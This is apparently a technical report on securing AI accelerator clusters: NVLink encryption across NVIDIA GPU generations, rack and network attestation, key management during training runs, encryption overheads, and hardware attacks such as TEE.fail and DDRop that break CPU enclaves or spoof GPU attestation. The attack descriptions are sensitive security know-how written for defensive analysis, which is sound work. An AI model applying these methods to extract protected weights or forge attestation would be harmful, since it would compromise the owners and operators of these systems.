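NVIDIA GPUs in the same server or rack exchange most of their data over NVLink. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic, but the whole group of GPUs is reserved for one customer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. For Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA describes a rack of 72 GPUs as a single TEE.

### Why the switches matter

NVLink traffic normally passes through switch chips called NVSwitches, which let a GPU use all its bandwidth to reach any other. Without them, eight GPUs would need 28 direct connections, and each GPU would have to divide its bandwidth among the other seven. An eight-GPU Hopper board has four NVSwitches, and a Vera Rubin rack has nine trays of them, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026).

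If the traffic is unencrypted, a switch with malicious firmware can copy weights or change gradients. A switch with genuine firmware can also be dangerous if an attacker controls the fabric manager, the software that configures the switches and decides which GPUs can reach each other. For example, if GPUs 1 to 4 work for one customer and GPUs 5 to 8 for another, the attacker could connect the two groups and let GPU 5 read GPU 4's memory.

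If the GPUs encrypt their traffic for each other, a malicious switch cannot read the messages and can only delay, drop or misdirect them. However, NVIDIA's switches can also save bandwidth by adding up gradients from several GPUs in transit. If a system uses this feature, the switch must decrypt the gradients to add them, so the model's owner has to trust and verify the switch too.

### Hopper: one customer per board

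In Hopper's ordinary confidential mode, each CVM gets one GPU. Several CVMs can share a server, but their GPUs cannot exchange data directly. A model that needs more than one GPU must run in Protected PCIe mode, in which the hypervisor assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one CVM. No other customer has a GPU on the board, and the CVM, rather than the host, controls the switches.

Protected PCIe encrypts traffic over PCIe between the CVM and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink. NVIDIA said when it announced the mode's general release that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Data is therefore unencrypted on the wiring between the GPUs and inside the switches, as it is in GPU memory. A host administrator cannot reach it there, but someone who taps the NVLink wiring could read weights or change gradients. This would probably take more skill than tapping PCIe,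 because the NVLink wiring runs across the circuit board and has no slot for an adapter.

Because the switches handle readable data, NVIDIA extended attestation to cover them. A customer has to check eight GPUs and four switches, in addition to the CPU's report on the CVM.

NVIDIA (2025) lists many restrictions on Protected PCIe in its release notes. It works only on air-cooled boards with eight GPUs and supports only the NCCL communication library. GPUs cannot access each other's memory over PCIe, and developers cannot use NVIDIA's profiling tools.

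This mode also lacks the automatic key replacement described earlier for NVIDIA's encrypted sessions. If a copy engine runs out of counter values, its transfers fail and the program crashes, but no data leaks because no value is used twice. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker could collect large amounts of data encrypted with the same key and try to break it. Getting new keys requires shutting down the CVM and starting it again, which would interrupt a long training run.

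### Blackwell: encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic in hardware at close to full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. VentureBeat puts NVLink's speed on Blackwell at 1.8 TB per second for each GPU, or 900 GB per second in each direction. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second between a CVM and a GPU, so weights can move between GPUs about 90 times as fast as they arrive from the CVM.

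NVIDIA described this mode before customers could use it. The August 2025 version of Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper includes a mode in which one CVM controls up to eight Blackwell GPUs over encrypted NVLink, but the release notes from the same month limited each CVM to one GPU, a restriction NVIDIA called temporary. On the forum, a user who had assigned eight GPUs to one CVM reported that NVLink did not appear, and was promised support in an upcoming release. In a later message, someone reported working systems with eight B200s and driver version 590.

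NVIDIA has since released the feature. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists the HGX B200 and B300 boards as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* guide for container users, all the GPUs on a server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same CVM. A cloud company that follows this guide cannot rent out four of the eight GPUs as confidential and the rest as ordinary ones.

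In March 2026, Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced that it had B200 servers in production with encrypted NVLink traffic and attestation through Intel's Trust Authority. The announcement and the forum message are good evidence that the mode works outside NVIDIA's laboratories, but weaker evidence that the encryption is sound, because neither describes a test of it. A tester could record the signals on a link and check that they are unreadable, or alter a message and check that the receiving GPU rejects it.

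The white paper explains how the driver and a GPU agree on session keys, but not how the GPUs get their NVLink keys. The driver might create the keys and send them to the GPUs, or the GPUs might agree on them directly. Which method is used makes little difference if an attacker has already broken into the only CVM, but it matters much more in a rack with several CVMs, where a break-in to one should not reveal the keys of the others.

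It is also unclear whether the data stays encrypted inside the switches. Corvex describes encrypted communication "across" NVLink and NVSwitch, which could mean that only the GPUs have the keys, or that each switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again.

Another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, has to protect a different link, the one between the GPU and its memory. The memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where an attacker could tap their connections, so the GPU encrypts everything it writes to them. In the August 2025 release, each CVM could use only one of these GPUs.

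### Vera Rubin: a rack as one TEE

NVIDIA's Blackwell generation included racks of 72 GPUs, but they were poorly suited to its existing form of confidential computing, in which the GPUs had always relied on a CPU's TEE. The Grace CPUs in those racks have no TEE, according to a comparison in NVIDIA's overview of the Rubin platform. The new Vera CPU has one, and NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a "unified security domain" of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

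Encryption matters more in a rack than on a single board because the links are easier to reach. The Decoder reports that the NVLink connections in a Vera Rubin rack use 5,000 copper cables totaling more than two miles. A planned successor will join eight racks into one NVLink network of 576 GPUs, partly with optical connections, so some traffic will leave the rack.

The rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. A virtual machine normally runs on a single server, so a job that uses the whole rack would need at least 18 CVMs, one per tray. These CVMs have to recognise each other and agree on which GPUs and switches belong to the job. In the summary of their June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson mention a "multi-node solution" but do not explain how it works.

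VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that the rack encrypts every bus, but added that the benefits depend on whether "the attestation claims hold up in production". NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that it was increasing production, and it names CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as companies with running racks. Running racks do not show that these companies' customers can use the rack as one TEE. In April, for example, Google presented its Vera Rubin racks as bare-metal machines and separately previewed confidential virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026).

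On a bare-metal machine, the customer's operating system runs without the cloud company's hypervisor. In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which is meant to let AI companies run their models on rented servers without giving the server's owner access. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell racks and to Rubin servers with eight GPUs and x86 processors. Google is adding support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 racks.

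Since Grace has no TEE, the Grace Blackwell racks must protect data another way. Sina mentions hardware isolation, attestation and access control, but gives no details. If nothing encrypts Grace's memory, an attacker with a probe could read any weights that pass through it. Customers should find out what protects the CPU before treating these racks as equivalent to Vera Rubin.

| | Hopper, Protected PCIe | Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
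|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of trust | One CVM with eight GPUs and four switches | One CVM with up to eight GPUs | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their links |
| What the customer attests | CVM, GPUs and switches | CVM and GPUs; the switches' role is unclear | CPUs, GPUs and switches |
| Who sets up the link keys | Nobody, because the links are unencrypted | Not explained in the white paper | Not explained on NVIDIA's product page |
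| Where readable data appears outside the CPU | GPU memory, NVLink and switches | GPU memory, possibly switches | Inside the GPUs, possibly switches |
| Supported layout | Air-cooled HGX boards with eight GPUs | HGX B200 and B300 boards | Complete racks |
| Status | Released | Released; customers report that it works | Racks in use; confidential operation across a rack announced |

### How a rack proves what it contains

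To verify a rack, a customer has to collect evidence from many separate parts. NVIDIA's attestation guide for the switch tray of a GB200 rack, which belongs to the Blackwell generation, describes six devices with their own private keys:

| Device with its own key | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Root of trust for the management controller | The controller's firmware |
| Root of trust for the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | The FPGA's configuration |
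| Root of trust for the tray's CPU | The CPU's boot firmware |
| Two roots of trust for the NVSwitches | The switches' firmware |
| TPM of the tray's CPU | The bootloaders of the switch's operating system and some boot settings |

The five roots of trust are separate security chips, and each also measures its own firmware. A rack with nine such trays would have 54 identities for its switches alone. Adding one identity for each of the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs would bring the total to 162, not counting the network cards or the management controllers in the compute trays.

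The customer collects a switch tray's evidence as follows:

1. The verifier logs in to the tray's management controller over a separate network port and requests a list of the components.
2. It downloads the certificate chain for each component.
3. It sends a nonce for each component. The controller passes the nonce on, using SPDM, and requests signed measurements.
4. The controller collects the measurements in the background. The verifier asks at intervals whether they are ready and then downloads them.
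5. The verifier gets the TPM's report through the tray's CPU, because the management controller does not provide it.

The management controller does not have the private keys, so an attacker who takes it over cannot forge a report. But the attacker could leave a component off the list or forward the verifier's requests to a genuine tray elsewhere. The verifier therefore needs its own record of each tray's components and their identities.

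NVIDIA's command-line tool for the tray also makes the nonce optional. If the user omits it, the management controller chooses one. A compromised controller could then replay a report from before the attack, because the verifier would have no expected nonce to compare with the one in the report.

The guide lists firmware as the measured content for the switches. A verifier that checks only the firmware would accept a switch with approved firmware even if the fabric manager had connected it to the wrong GPUs. According to NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 driver, the fabric manager divides a rack into partitions, and by default a GPU needs a reset when it moves between partitions. The reset erases a confidential GPU's memory, so the GPU cannot carry one customer's data into another customer's partition.

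The release notes also describe how a rack can keep working, at reduced bandwidth, after someone removes a switch tray. This helps operators make repairs, but it means the set of devices can change after the customer has checked it. The customer would have to attest a replacement tray before it carries any confidential data.

Even 162 valid reports would not prove that all the parts are in the same rack, which is the binding problem discussed earlier. Nertney and Gilson add that manufacturers implement the standards inconsistently, and that standards for attestation policies (the rules by which a verifier accepts or rejects a system) have gaps. For example, if one of the 54 identities in the switch trays reports outdated firmware, a verifier could reject the entire rack, exclude one tray or accept the risk, so two verifiers with different rules could disagree about whether to accept the same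 rack.

### Other manufacturers

Google connects its TPUs with its own scale-up link, the Inter-Chip Interconnect. Rajwade (2026), in *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, writes that data is encrypted as it moves between the thousands of connected TPU nodes that make up a pod. He also describes Google's Titan security chip as the root of trust for the whole server. In NVIDIA's design, by contrast, each GPU has its own certified key.

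Rajwade works for Google, but his article is an opinion piece, not a specification. He states that an accelerator's attestation report includes a hash of the model's weights, which is not true of the H100, so his technical details need confirmation. He does not explain who creates the keys for the links between TPUs, or whether one TPU checks another's identity. The credentials in Google's Private AI Compute belong to programs rather than to TPUs, so they do not settle these questions.

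AMD's Helios rack uses Instinct accelerators. VentureBeat contrasts it with NVIDIA's rack, saying that AMD prioritizes open standards, including Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), a standard for scale-up links. AMD's MI455X accelerator has an internal root of trust, which it might be able to use to prove its identity to another accelerator. VentureBeat's comparison covers the speed and memory of Helios but not whether its accelerators authenticate each other.

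An open standard would make authentication more complicated. On NVLink, every GPU and switch can have a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA. If a rack combines accelerators and switches from several companies, each device needs every company's root certificate, or the rack's owner has to issue a common set. A weakness in one manufacturer's certification process could then let a fake device into a rack made mostly of other companies' chips.

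A buyer therefore could not tell from UALink support alone how a particular rack handles authentication. The manufacturer would also have to specify who creates the link keys and what an accelerator checks before it accepts a partner. Buyers of Amazon's Trainium accelerators need the same information.

### Who introduces the accelerators to each other

None of these systems has been shown to meet the SL5 standard's requirement that accelerators authenticate each other without the host's help.

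| System | Who decides which accelerators exchange data | Do accelerators check each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | The CVM | The CVM checks them all |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | The CVM | Not explained in the white paper |
| Vera Rubin with CVMs | Probably the CVMs and the fabric manager | Not explained on NVIDIA's product page |
| Confidential Bare Metal | The customer's software, probably with a fabric manager | Not explained on NVIDIA's product page |
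| Google TPUs | Google's software and network | Unclear from Rajwade's account |

Hopper moves trust from the hypervisor to the confidential virtual machine (CVM). This helps customers who distrust their cloud provider, but the GPUs still accept the partners that the CVM gives them.

Blackwell protects the links better, but the CVM still controls the GPUs. Even if the GPUs agree on their NVLink keys without the CVM, the CVM can command any GPU to return its memory contents. To end this dependence on the CVM, a GPU would also have to reject any command that could expose the weights, regardless of the sender.

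If an attacker breaks into one of the 18 CVMs in a Vera Rubin rack, the four GPUs in that tray are compromised. The other 68 are safe only if they limit what those four can request over NVLink, but GPUs that train a model together normally have broad access to each other's memory. Without such limits, using 18 CVMs would give the attacker 18 possible ways into the same job instead of one.

Confidential Bare Metal gives the customer's own operating system the role that the CVM has elsewhere. An AI company may trust software that it wrote and checked itself, but an ordinary operating system, with its drivers and management tools, contains a great deal of code. An intruder who finds a flaw in it would have the same control over the GPUs as the company's own administrators.

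## Authentication and encryption across a training cluster

A training job too large for one rack sends gradients over the scale-out network. NVLink encryption covers only traffic on NVLink, so the gradients need separate protection on this network.

### From one rack to another

Suppose accelerator A in one rack sends a gradient to accelerator B in another. Without confidential computing, A's network card can read the gradient directly from A's memory and B's card can write it directly into B's memory, so the CPUs never handle the data. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA.

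Asad and Grunseid report that this shortcut does not work in confidential mode. The gradient has to take a longer route through both CVMs:

1. A encrypts the gradient with a key it shares with its CVM and writes it to a staging buffer.
2. A's CVM decrypts the gradient, encrypts it again for the network and passes it to the network card.
3. The switches forward the encrypted packets to B's server.
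4. B's CVM decrypts them, encrypts the gradient with a key it shares with B, and puts it in another staging buffer.
5. B fetches the gradient and decrypts it.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but their other figures can be used to estimate it roughly. A B200 and its CVM exchange about 10 GB per second over the encrypted path, while a GPU's network card can carry 100 GB per second. In the example from the first section, each of eight accelerators sends 7 GB of gradients per step. If each accelerator were in a different server, sending the gradients would take 0.07 seconds at the network card's full speed and at least 0.7 seconds over the encrypted path.

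TDISP, the standard for admitting devices to a CVM's trusted area, could restore the shortcut if the GPU and the network card both supported it.

### Where the encryption ends

The network encryption can end at four places, including a data-processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system, such as NVIDIA's BlueField-3.

| Where the encryption ends | What a compromised network card sees | What else must be trusted with readable gradients |
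|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Encrypted data, addresses, message sizes and timing | Nothing |
| Network card | The gradients | The PCIe link, unless it has its own encryption |
| DPU | The gradients, if the DPU is the compromised card | The DPU's software and administrators, and the PCIe link as above |
| CVM | The same as in the first row | The CVM's software |

A compromised card can delay or drop packets in all four cases. If the encryption ends at the card, the card can also change a gradient from +0.5 to −0.5 before encrypting it. B would accept the false gradient because the card would compute a correct tag for it.

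Ending encryption at a DPU keeps the network keys away from the host's operating system. However, a DPU runs much more software than a simple network card. In a cloud, the provider often administers the DPU, so a customer who distrusts the provider gains little.

If the network card or DPU handles readable gradients, the model's owner should verify it too. NVIDIA supports attestation over SPDM on its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards and its BlueField-3 DPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, the reference values for these devices cover only measurements that affect security. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how a verifier can remotely request a BlueField card's attestation report through the DPU's management controller.

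The verifier must find out by other means whether the card is connected to the right accelerator and who supplied its encryption keys.

### Encryption in network hardware

According to their sellers, dedicated circuits can encrypt network traffic much faster than the path between a CVM and GPU can carry data. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports NVIDIA's claim that its DOCA software platform supports encryption at up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second without using the host's CPU. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Complete Layer (UET-TSS-IP-369)* advertises a circuit design for network cards that encrypts at twice that speed.

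The protocol determines whether the switches can read the data. MACsec protects one link at a time, so each switch decrypts the packets and encrypts them again. IPsec can protect packets from one endpoint to the other, but it normally needs separate keys for each connection. IETF's *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026), a draft standard, warns that storing so many keys can strain a network device's memory. It proposes that devices derive keys when they need them, and lists large computing clusters as one use.

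Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI and scientific computing networks, uses a similar approach in its transport security sublayer (TSS). Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* argues that data centres need MACsec, IPsec and TSS together.

In TSS, a management entity gives the same secret key to all members of a "secure domain", which can be a single training job. In the mode for distributed jobs, each member derives its own sending key from the domain key and its network address (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*).

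In a toy version, the domain key is 40, and a member's sending key is the remainder when (40 + address)² is divided by 97. The member with address 5 encrypts with the key 85, and the member with address 6 encrypts with the key 79. A receiver calculates the same key from the domain key and the sender's address in the packet, so it needs to store only one secret for thousands of senders.

As with any group key, an attacker who extracts the domain key from one network card can read the whole domain's traffic and forge gradients in any member's name.

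TSS treats the switches as untrusted, but they can still mark packets to report congestion or cut packets short when a queue is full. Receivers cannot authenticate these changes, so a malicious switch could use them to slow the job, but it could not read or alter the encrypted gradients.

Encryption is optional in Ultra Ethernet, and the host normally handles the keys. In the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.2* (2026), the network card's driver requests a key from a privileged program on the host, which gets it from a key management system. The driver then loads the key into the card. The key can arrive "raw" or "wrapped" (encrypted with another key). An administrator of the host could copy a raw key and decrypt the whole domain's traffic, unless the program and the driver run in a confidential virtual machine. Wrapping prevents this only if the card alone can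 unwrap the key.

Even with a wrapped key, the members accept each other because the management entity gave them all the same secret. They do not check each other's certificates and firmware, which the SL5 standard would require accelerators to do.

TSS encryption ends at the network endpoint, which is usually the network card. Hoefler and colleagues suggest combining it with TDISP to protect the data between the card and memory. The specification also allows for endpoints built into accelerators, in which case the gradients would already be encrypted when they left the chip.

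### Changing keys during a run

A key can safely encrypt only a limited number of packets. Hoefler and colleagues give limits between 2²⁷ (134 million) and 2³⁴·⁵ (24 billion), depending on what is assumed about the attacker. A card that sends 100 GB per second in packets of 4,096 bytes reaches the lower limit in 5.5 seconds and the higher one in less than 17 minutes. If 1,000 such cards encrypted with the domain key directly, they would together reach the higher limit in about a second.

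Separate sending keys solve part of this problem. TSS can also use part of the packet counter when calculating the sending key, so the sender and receiver change to a new key at the same packet without exchanging a message. When the management entity replaces the domain key, receivers keep both the old and new keys for a while so they can still decrypt packets in transit.

The automatic key changes do not lock out a former member, because anyone with the domain key can calculate every sending key derived from it. To remove a member, the management entity must give everyone else a new domain key.

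### Admitting thousands of devices

Before a job on 10,000 accelerators starts, a verifier may have to check all 10,000 accelerators and as many network cards. If each check took one second, a single verifier would need more than five and a half hours, but 100 verifiers working in parallel would need less than four minutes. Each accelerator could then receive a membership credential and present it to the accelerators it exchanges data with.

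NVIDIA FLARE is software for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together but keep their data at their own sites. Its documentation describes how participants attest to each other. When a site joins, it sends the server a token with evidence about its hardware and software. The server checks the token and replies with its own, which the site checks. All sites then exchange new tokens at regular intervals, and the server checks all tokens again before a job starts. If a token fails a check, the whole system shuts down.

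This works for a few hospitals. Ten sites that all check each other need 90 checks per round, but 10,000 accelerators would need almost 100 million. Shutting down at every failure would also be impractical. If each accelerator fails once every five years on average, a job using 10,000 of them loses one about every 4.4 hours.

FLARE skips attestation checks for sites that do not use confidential computing. A group that wants every participant to be attested must therefore exclude them. The checks apply to each site's computing environment, so they do not establish whether one accelerator has authenticated another.

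### Replacing a failed accelerator

The following procedure is hypothetical. A job has 1,000 accelerators, and its owner runs a key server that issues credentials and keys. The job is using group key 40. At step 52,300, accelerator 412 stops responding. The latest checkpoint is from step 52,000.

1. The other 999 accelerators stop training. The key server withdraws accelerator 412's credential.
2. The cloud company offers a spare, accelerator 1,001. The verifier sends it a nonce and checks its certificates, firmware and revocation status, as well as the CVM that controls it.
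3. The owner's server signs a new manifest in which 1,001 replaces 412. The manifest also contains the hash of the checkpoint from step 52,000.
4. The server picks a new group key, 52, and encrypts it separately for each of the 1,000 current members. By the toy rule above, the sending key of the member with address 5 changes from 85 to 48.
5. Accelerator 1,001 receives the checkpoint key and loads the part of the model that 412 was working on. The others reload their own parts.
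6. All the accelerators confirm that they have the new manifest, delete the old group key and repeat the 300 lost steps.

The new group key is necessary because accelerator 412 may still work. A hostile operator could have disconnected it, and anyone who extracted the old key from it could decrypt later traffic if the job still used that key. An operator could also cause a failure so that a manipulated spare joins the job. The check in step 2 therefore has to be as strict as the one at the start of the run, even if it delays thousands of accelerators.

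New keys also prevent the accelerators from using the same message counter values twice under one key, which would happen if they went back to step 52,000 with the old keys and reset their counters.

### Revoking a device during a run

A manufacturer may revoke a certificate three weeks into a training run, and the job's owner will notice only if the verifier checks again. NVIDIA's sample revocation response is valid for a day, which suggests checking at least once a day.

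If only one accelerator is revoked, the owner can remove and replace it, as in the example. But the device may have been sending false gradients for some time, so the owner should also restart training from a checkpoint saved before the suspected break-in, which could mean losing days of work.

If the firmware of every accelerator has a flaw, the owner must choose between stopping the job and continuing with the flawed version. Stopping immediately is safest, but the accelerators may be idle until the manufacturer has repaired the firmware and the verifier has checked them all again. If exploiting the flaw requires physical access and the owner trusts the data centre's staff, it could be reasonable to continue until the next planned break. The owner should decide in advance which flaws justify stopping, because a verifier that automatically rejects every outdated version could stop the entire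 run.

### Resuming from encrypted checkpoints

An accelerator loses its session keys at a reset, so a checkpoint needs a key that lasts longer. That key should not be tied to one chip, because any approved replacement must be able to open the checkpoint. The owner's server can keep the key and release it to an accelerator only after attestation.

Encrypting each file separately does not fully protect a checkpoint split across many files. For example, the host could return 999 parts from step 52,000 and one from step 51,000. Each part would have a valid authentication tag, but together they would form a damaged model. The owner can prevent this by signing a list with the step number and the hash of every part. The server must also keep a record of the latest step, or the host could supply a complete but outdated checkpoint.

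Encrypting checkpoints need not take much time. A model with a trillion weights has a 12 TB checkpoint if each weight needs 12 bytes for the master copy and the optimizer's values. If 10,000 accelerators each save an equal share, each encrypts 1.2 GB, which takes about 0.12 seconds at 10 GB per second. Writing the data to storage may take longer. Encrypting the exchange of gradients is a greater concern for performance because the exchange happens at every step.

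### What encryption costs during training

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* reports very high overhead from encrypting gradients sent between NVIDIA H100s. The researchers trained seven models on two, four and eight GPUs: two ResNet image models, four language models from the BERT and GPT-2 families, and GraphSAGE, which analyses networks of connected items. Each GPU had a complete copy of the model.

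Encryption made a training step on four GPUs take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, the largest model, because of the number of messages the GPUs had to encrypt and decrypt. With *n* GPUs, adding up one set of gradients by the ring method takes 2(*n* − 1) rounds. Every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another in each round, so it performs 4(*n* − 1) operations per set. GPT-2 XL's gradients were divided into 142 sets, which required 1,704 operations per GPU in each step, compared with 24 for GraphSAGE, which had only two sets.

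Training software normally sends gradients in small sets so that the GPU can keep computing during each transfer. Encryption took so long that sending small sets no longer helped. When the researchers combined the gradients into larger sets, a GPT-2 XL step on four GPUs took 3.03 times as long as without protection.

These results do not measure the overhead of current products. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this kind of protected training, so the researchers wrote their own encryption software for the GPUs. GPT-2 XL also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation between gradient exchanges.

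Asad and Grunseid measured training in 2026 on eight B200s, which encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. The overhead was much lower:

| Hardware | Model | Encryption between GPUs | Time per step, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100s | GPT-2 XL, default settings | Researchers' software | 41.6 |
| Four H100s | GPT-2 XL, larger sets of gradients | Researchers' software | 3.03 |
| Eight B200s | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | NVLink hardware | 1.13 |
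| Eight B200s | 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | NVLink hardware | 1.24 |
| Eight B200s | About 43 billion weights, only some used for each input | NVLink hardware | 1.11 |

The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from the hardware alone. Asad and Grunseid attribute all the remaining overhead to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Encryption reduced the speed of bulk copies over NVLink by about 11%, but made small writes to another GPU take four times as long.

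The paper attributes the higher overhead with 8-bit numbers to a shorter step, which makes communication a larger part of it. Its own measurements do not fit this explanation, because without protection a step took longer with 8-bit numbers (14.5 seconds) than with 16-bit numbers (13.95 seconds).

All these tests took place inside one server, so the results do not include the cost of the detour through the CVMs.

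### Moving the GPU instead of the data

*GPU Travelling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to move training data to a GPU without using the network. It is for organisations that want to train a model on their combined data without showing it to each other. Each organisation has its data in its own CVM, and another CVM, the orchestrator, runs the training. Normally, the organisations would send their data to the orchestrator over an encrypted network connection. In GPU Travelling, a switch instead connects the GPU to each organisation's CVM in turn, and the CVM copies its data straight into the GPU.

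The researchers changed NVIDIA's driver and built a virtual PCIe switch to avoid the usual reset between CVMs, which would erase the model. The slides for their talk, *GPU Traveling* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues), show the sequence:

1. The organisations attest the orchestrator, and the orchestrator attests the GPU and loads the model.
2. The orchestrator reserves part of the GPU's memory for data. It connects the GPU to the first organisation's CVM and sends that CVM the session keys.
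3. The CVM copies its data into the GPU, and the switch reconnects the GPU to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator loads its program again and trains on the data.
5. It erases the data and changes the session keys, and the GPU moves on to the next organisation.

This is possible because the GPU does not attest the CVM and obeys any machine that has the current keys.

The researchers built a prototype with an H100 and Intel's CPU TEE, and compared it with an encrypted network connection for 512 MiB of data:

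| Network speed | Network transfer | GPU Travelling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 megabits per second | 1,116 seconds | 1.0 second |
| 100 megabits per second | 60 seconds | 1.0 second |
| About 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 seconds | 1.0 second |

The effect on total training time was often small. In a GPT-2 test that took about 1,230 seconds, transferring the data over the fastest of these connections added only 7 seconds. Zhao and colleagues estimate that their method would still be twice as fast as sending 1 GiB of data over a 10-gigabit network. But switching the GPU takes about 0.3 seconds, so a modern cluster's 800-gigabit network could probably deliver the data sooner.

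GPU Travelling protects each organisation's data from the others, but it does not protect the model from a malicious participant. While a participant's CVM has the session keys, it might find and copy the weights. The researchers suggest that NVIDIA could change its firmware to restrict each CVM to the memory reserved for data. Without such a change, the method is unsuitable for a developer who wants to keep the weights secret from the data owners.

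### Use in frontier training runs

It is not publicly known whether any company has trained a frontier model on accelerators that authenticate each other directly. Many cloud companies are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Tech Edition names Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and SpaceXAI, among others, but does not say whether they use it for large training runs.

The detour through the CVMs is a strong reason to doubt that the largest runs on Hopper or Blackwell GPUs have used confidential mode across servers. However, a company could have private hardware or software that avoids the detour, and it might keep this secret. *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, August 2025) still listed efficient attestation, key management and secure interconnects among the problems to solve before confidential computing could cover whole clusters of accelerators.

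## Attacks that have broken these protections

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs depend on a TEE in the host CPU, and researchers have broken both Intel's and AMD's CPU TEEs several times since 2025. Some of these attacks require a few minutes of physical access to the server. Others require only control of the hypervisor and sometimes the boot firmware, which the design assumes an attacker already has. None of the attacks extracted the GPU's keys, but an attacker could still have obtained a model's weights.

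### Reading the CPU's memory

A CPU with a TEE encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. Current server CPUs from Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Suppose the CPU encrypts the digit 4 at some address as 71 and the digit 9 as 38. An attacker who has seen the CPU store known digits there can record the encrypted form of each one. If 71 appears again at that address while the CPU is working with a secret key, the attacker learns that one digit of the key is 4 without decrypting anything.

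In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness with a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker must also control the host's operating system.

TEE.fail became public in October 2025. It works with DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use, whereas two related attacks from a month earlier, Wiretap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with the older DDR4. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the physical part of the attack takes about three minutes and that one version of the attack device fits into a briefcase.

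The researchers recovered the key that a fifth-generation Intel Xeon uses to certify its attestation keys, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign a report about any software on any computer, including one without a TEE. On an AMD Zen 5 processor, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a CVM, but not the CPU's attestation key. AMD had added a feature that prevents the hypervisor from reading a CVM's memory even in encrypted form, but it does not block a device attached to the memory itself.

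Chuang and colleagues then tested the stolen Intel key against copies of real services. One was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and uses Intel's TEE so that its participants need not trust each other. A dishonest participant with the key could have read confidential transactions and profited from them unnoticed.

Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough. In an attack on another blockchain service, Secret Network, the researchers took the service's own secret directly from protected memory instead of going after the attestation key. A GPU's session keys are also in the CVM's memory, so they are a plausible target, although the researchers do not report trying to get them.

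### A borrowed GPU report

The researchers defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. They signed a false report that a genuine CVM was running the expected software, and combined it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The combination passed because the GPU's report does not identify which CVM is using the GPU. The researchers ran a programming notebook and a language model's user interface this way, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

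If a model owner's key server checked that the GPU was authentic and approved and that its report was fresh, every check would pass, because all three were true of the borrowed GPU. The server would then send the decryption key to a machine whose operator could read everything. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs whose reports have this weakness.

Goodin attributes the failure of all three companies' TEEs to deterministic encryption, but this is only indirectly true for NVIDIA. The GPU's keys, firmware checks and encryption of PCIe traffic all worked. The weak point was the link between the GPU's report and the CVM. That link depends on the CPU's report, which the researchers could forge.

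NVIDIA told Goodin that its GPUs are at less risk when the operator restricts physical access and uses a CPU TEE such as Intel's TDX. Since the researchers had stolen a key used to attest TDX, only restricting physical access helps against this attack.

### Making the CPU accept old data

TEE.fail only records memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from parts that cost $159, that can also interfere with it. The device drops selected writes without alerting the CPU. If the CPU replaces a 5 with a 6 and the device drops that write, the CPU will later read the 5, decrypt it correctly and continue. Memory encryption on these servers keeps data secret but cannot detect when it is out of date. NVIDIA's PCIe encryption can detect out-of-date data because both ends count the messages.

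The attacker needs to visit the server once to install the device. After that, the attack runs entirely in software, with control of the hypervisor and boot firmware. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed two uses of it on Intel TDX:

- **Reading a victim's CVM.** The attacker corrupts the setting that forbids debugging. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the hypervisor can then copy the CVM's unencrypted memory. The attacker afterwards restores the setting, so the CVM's attestation looks normal.
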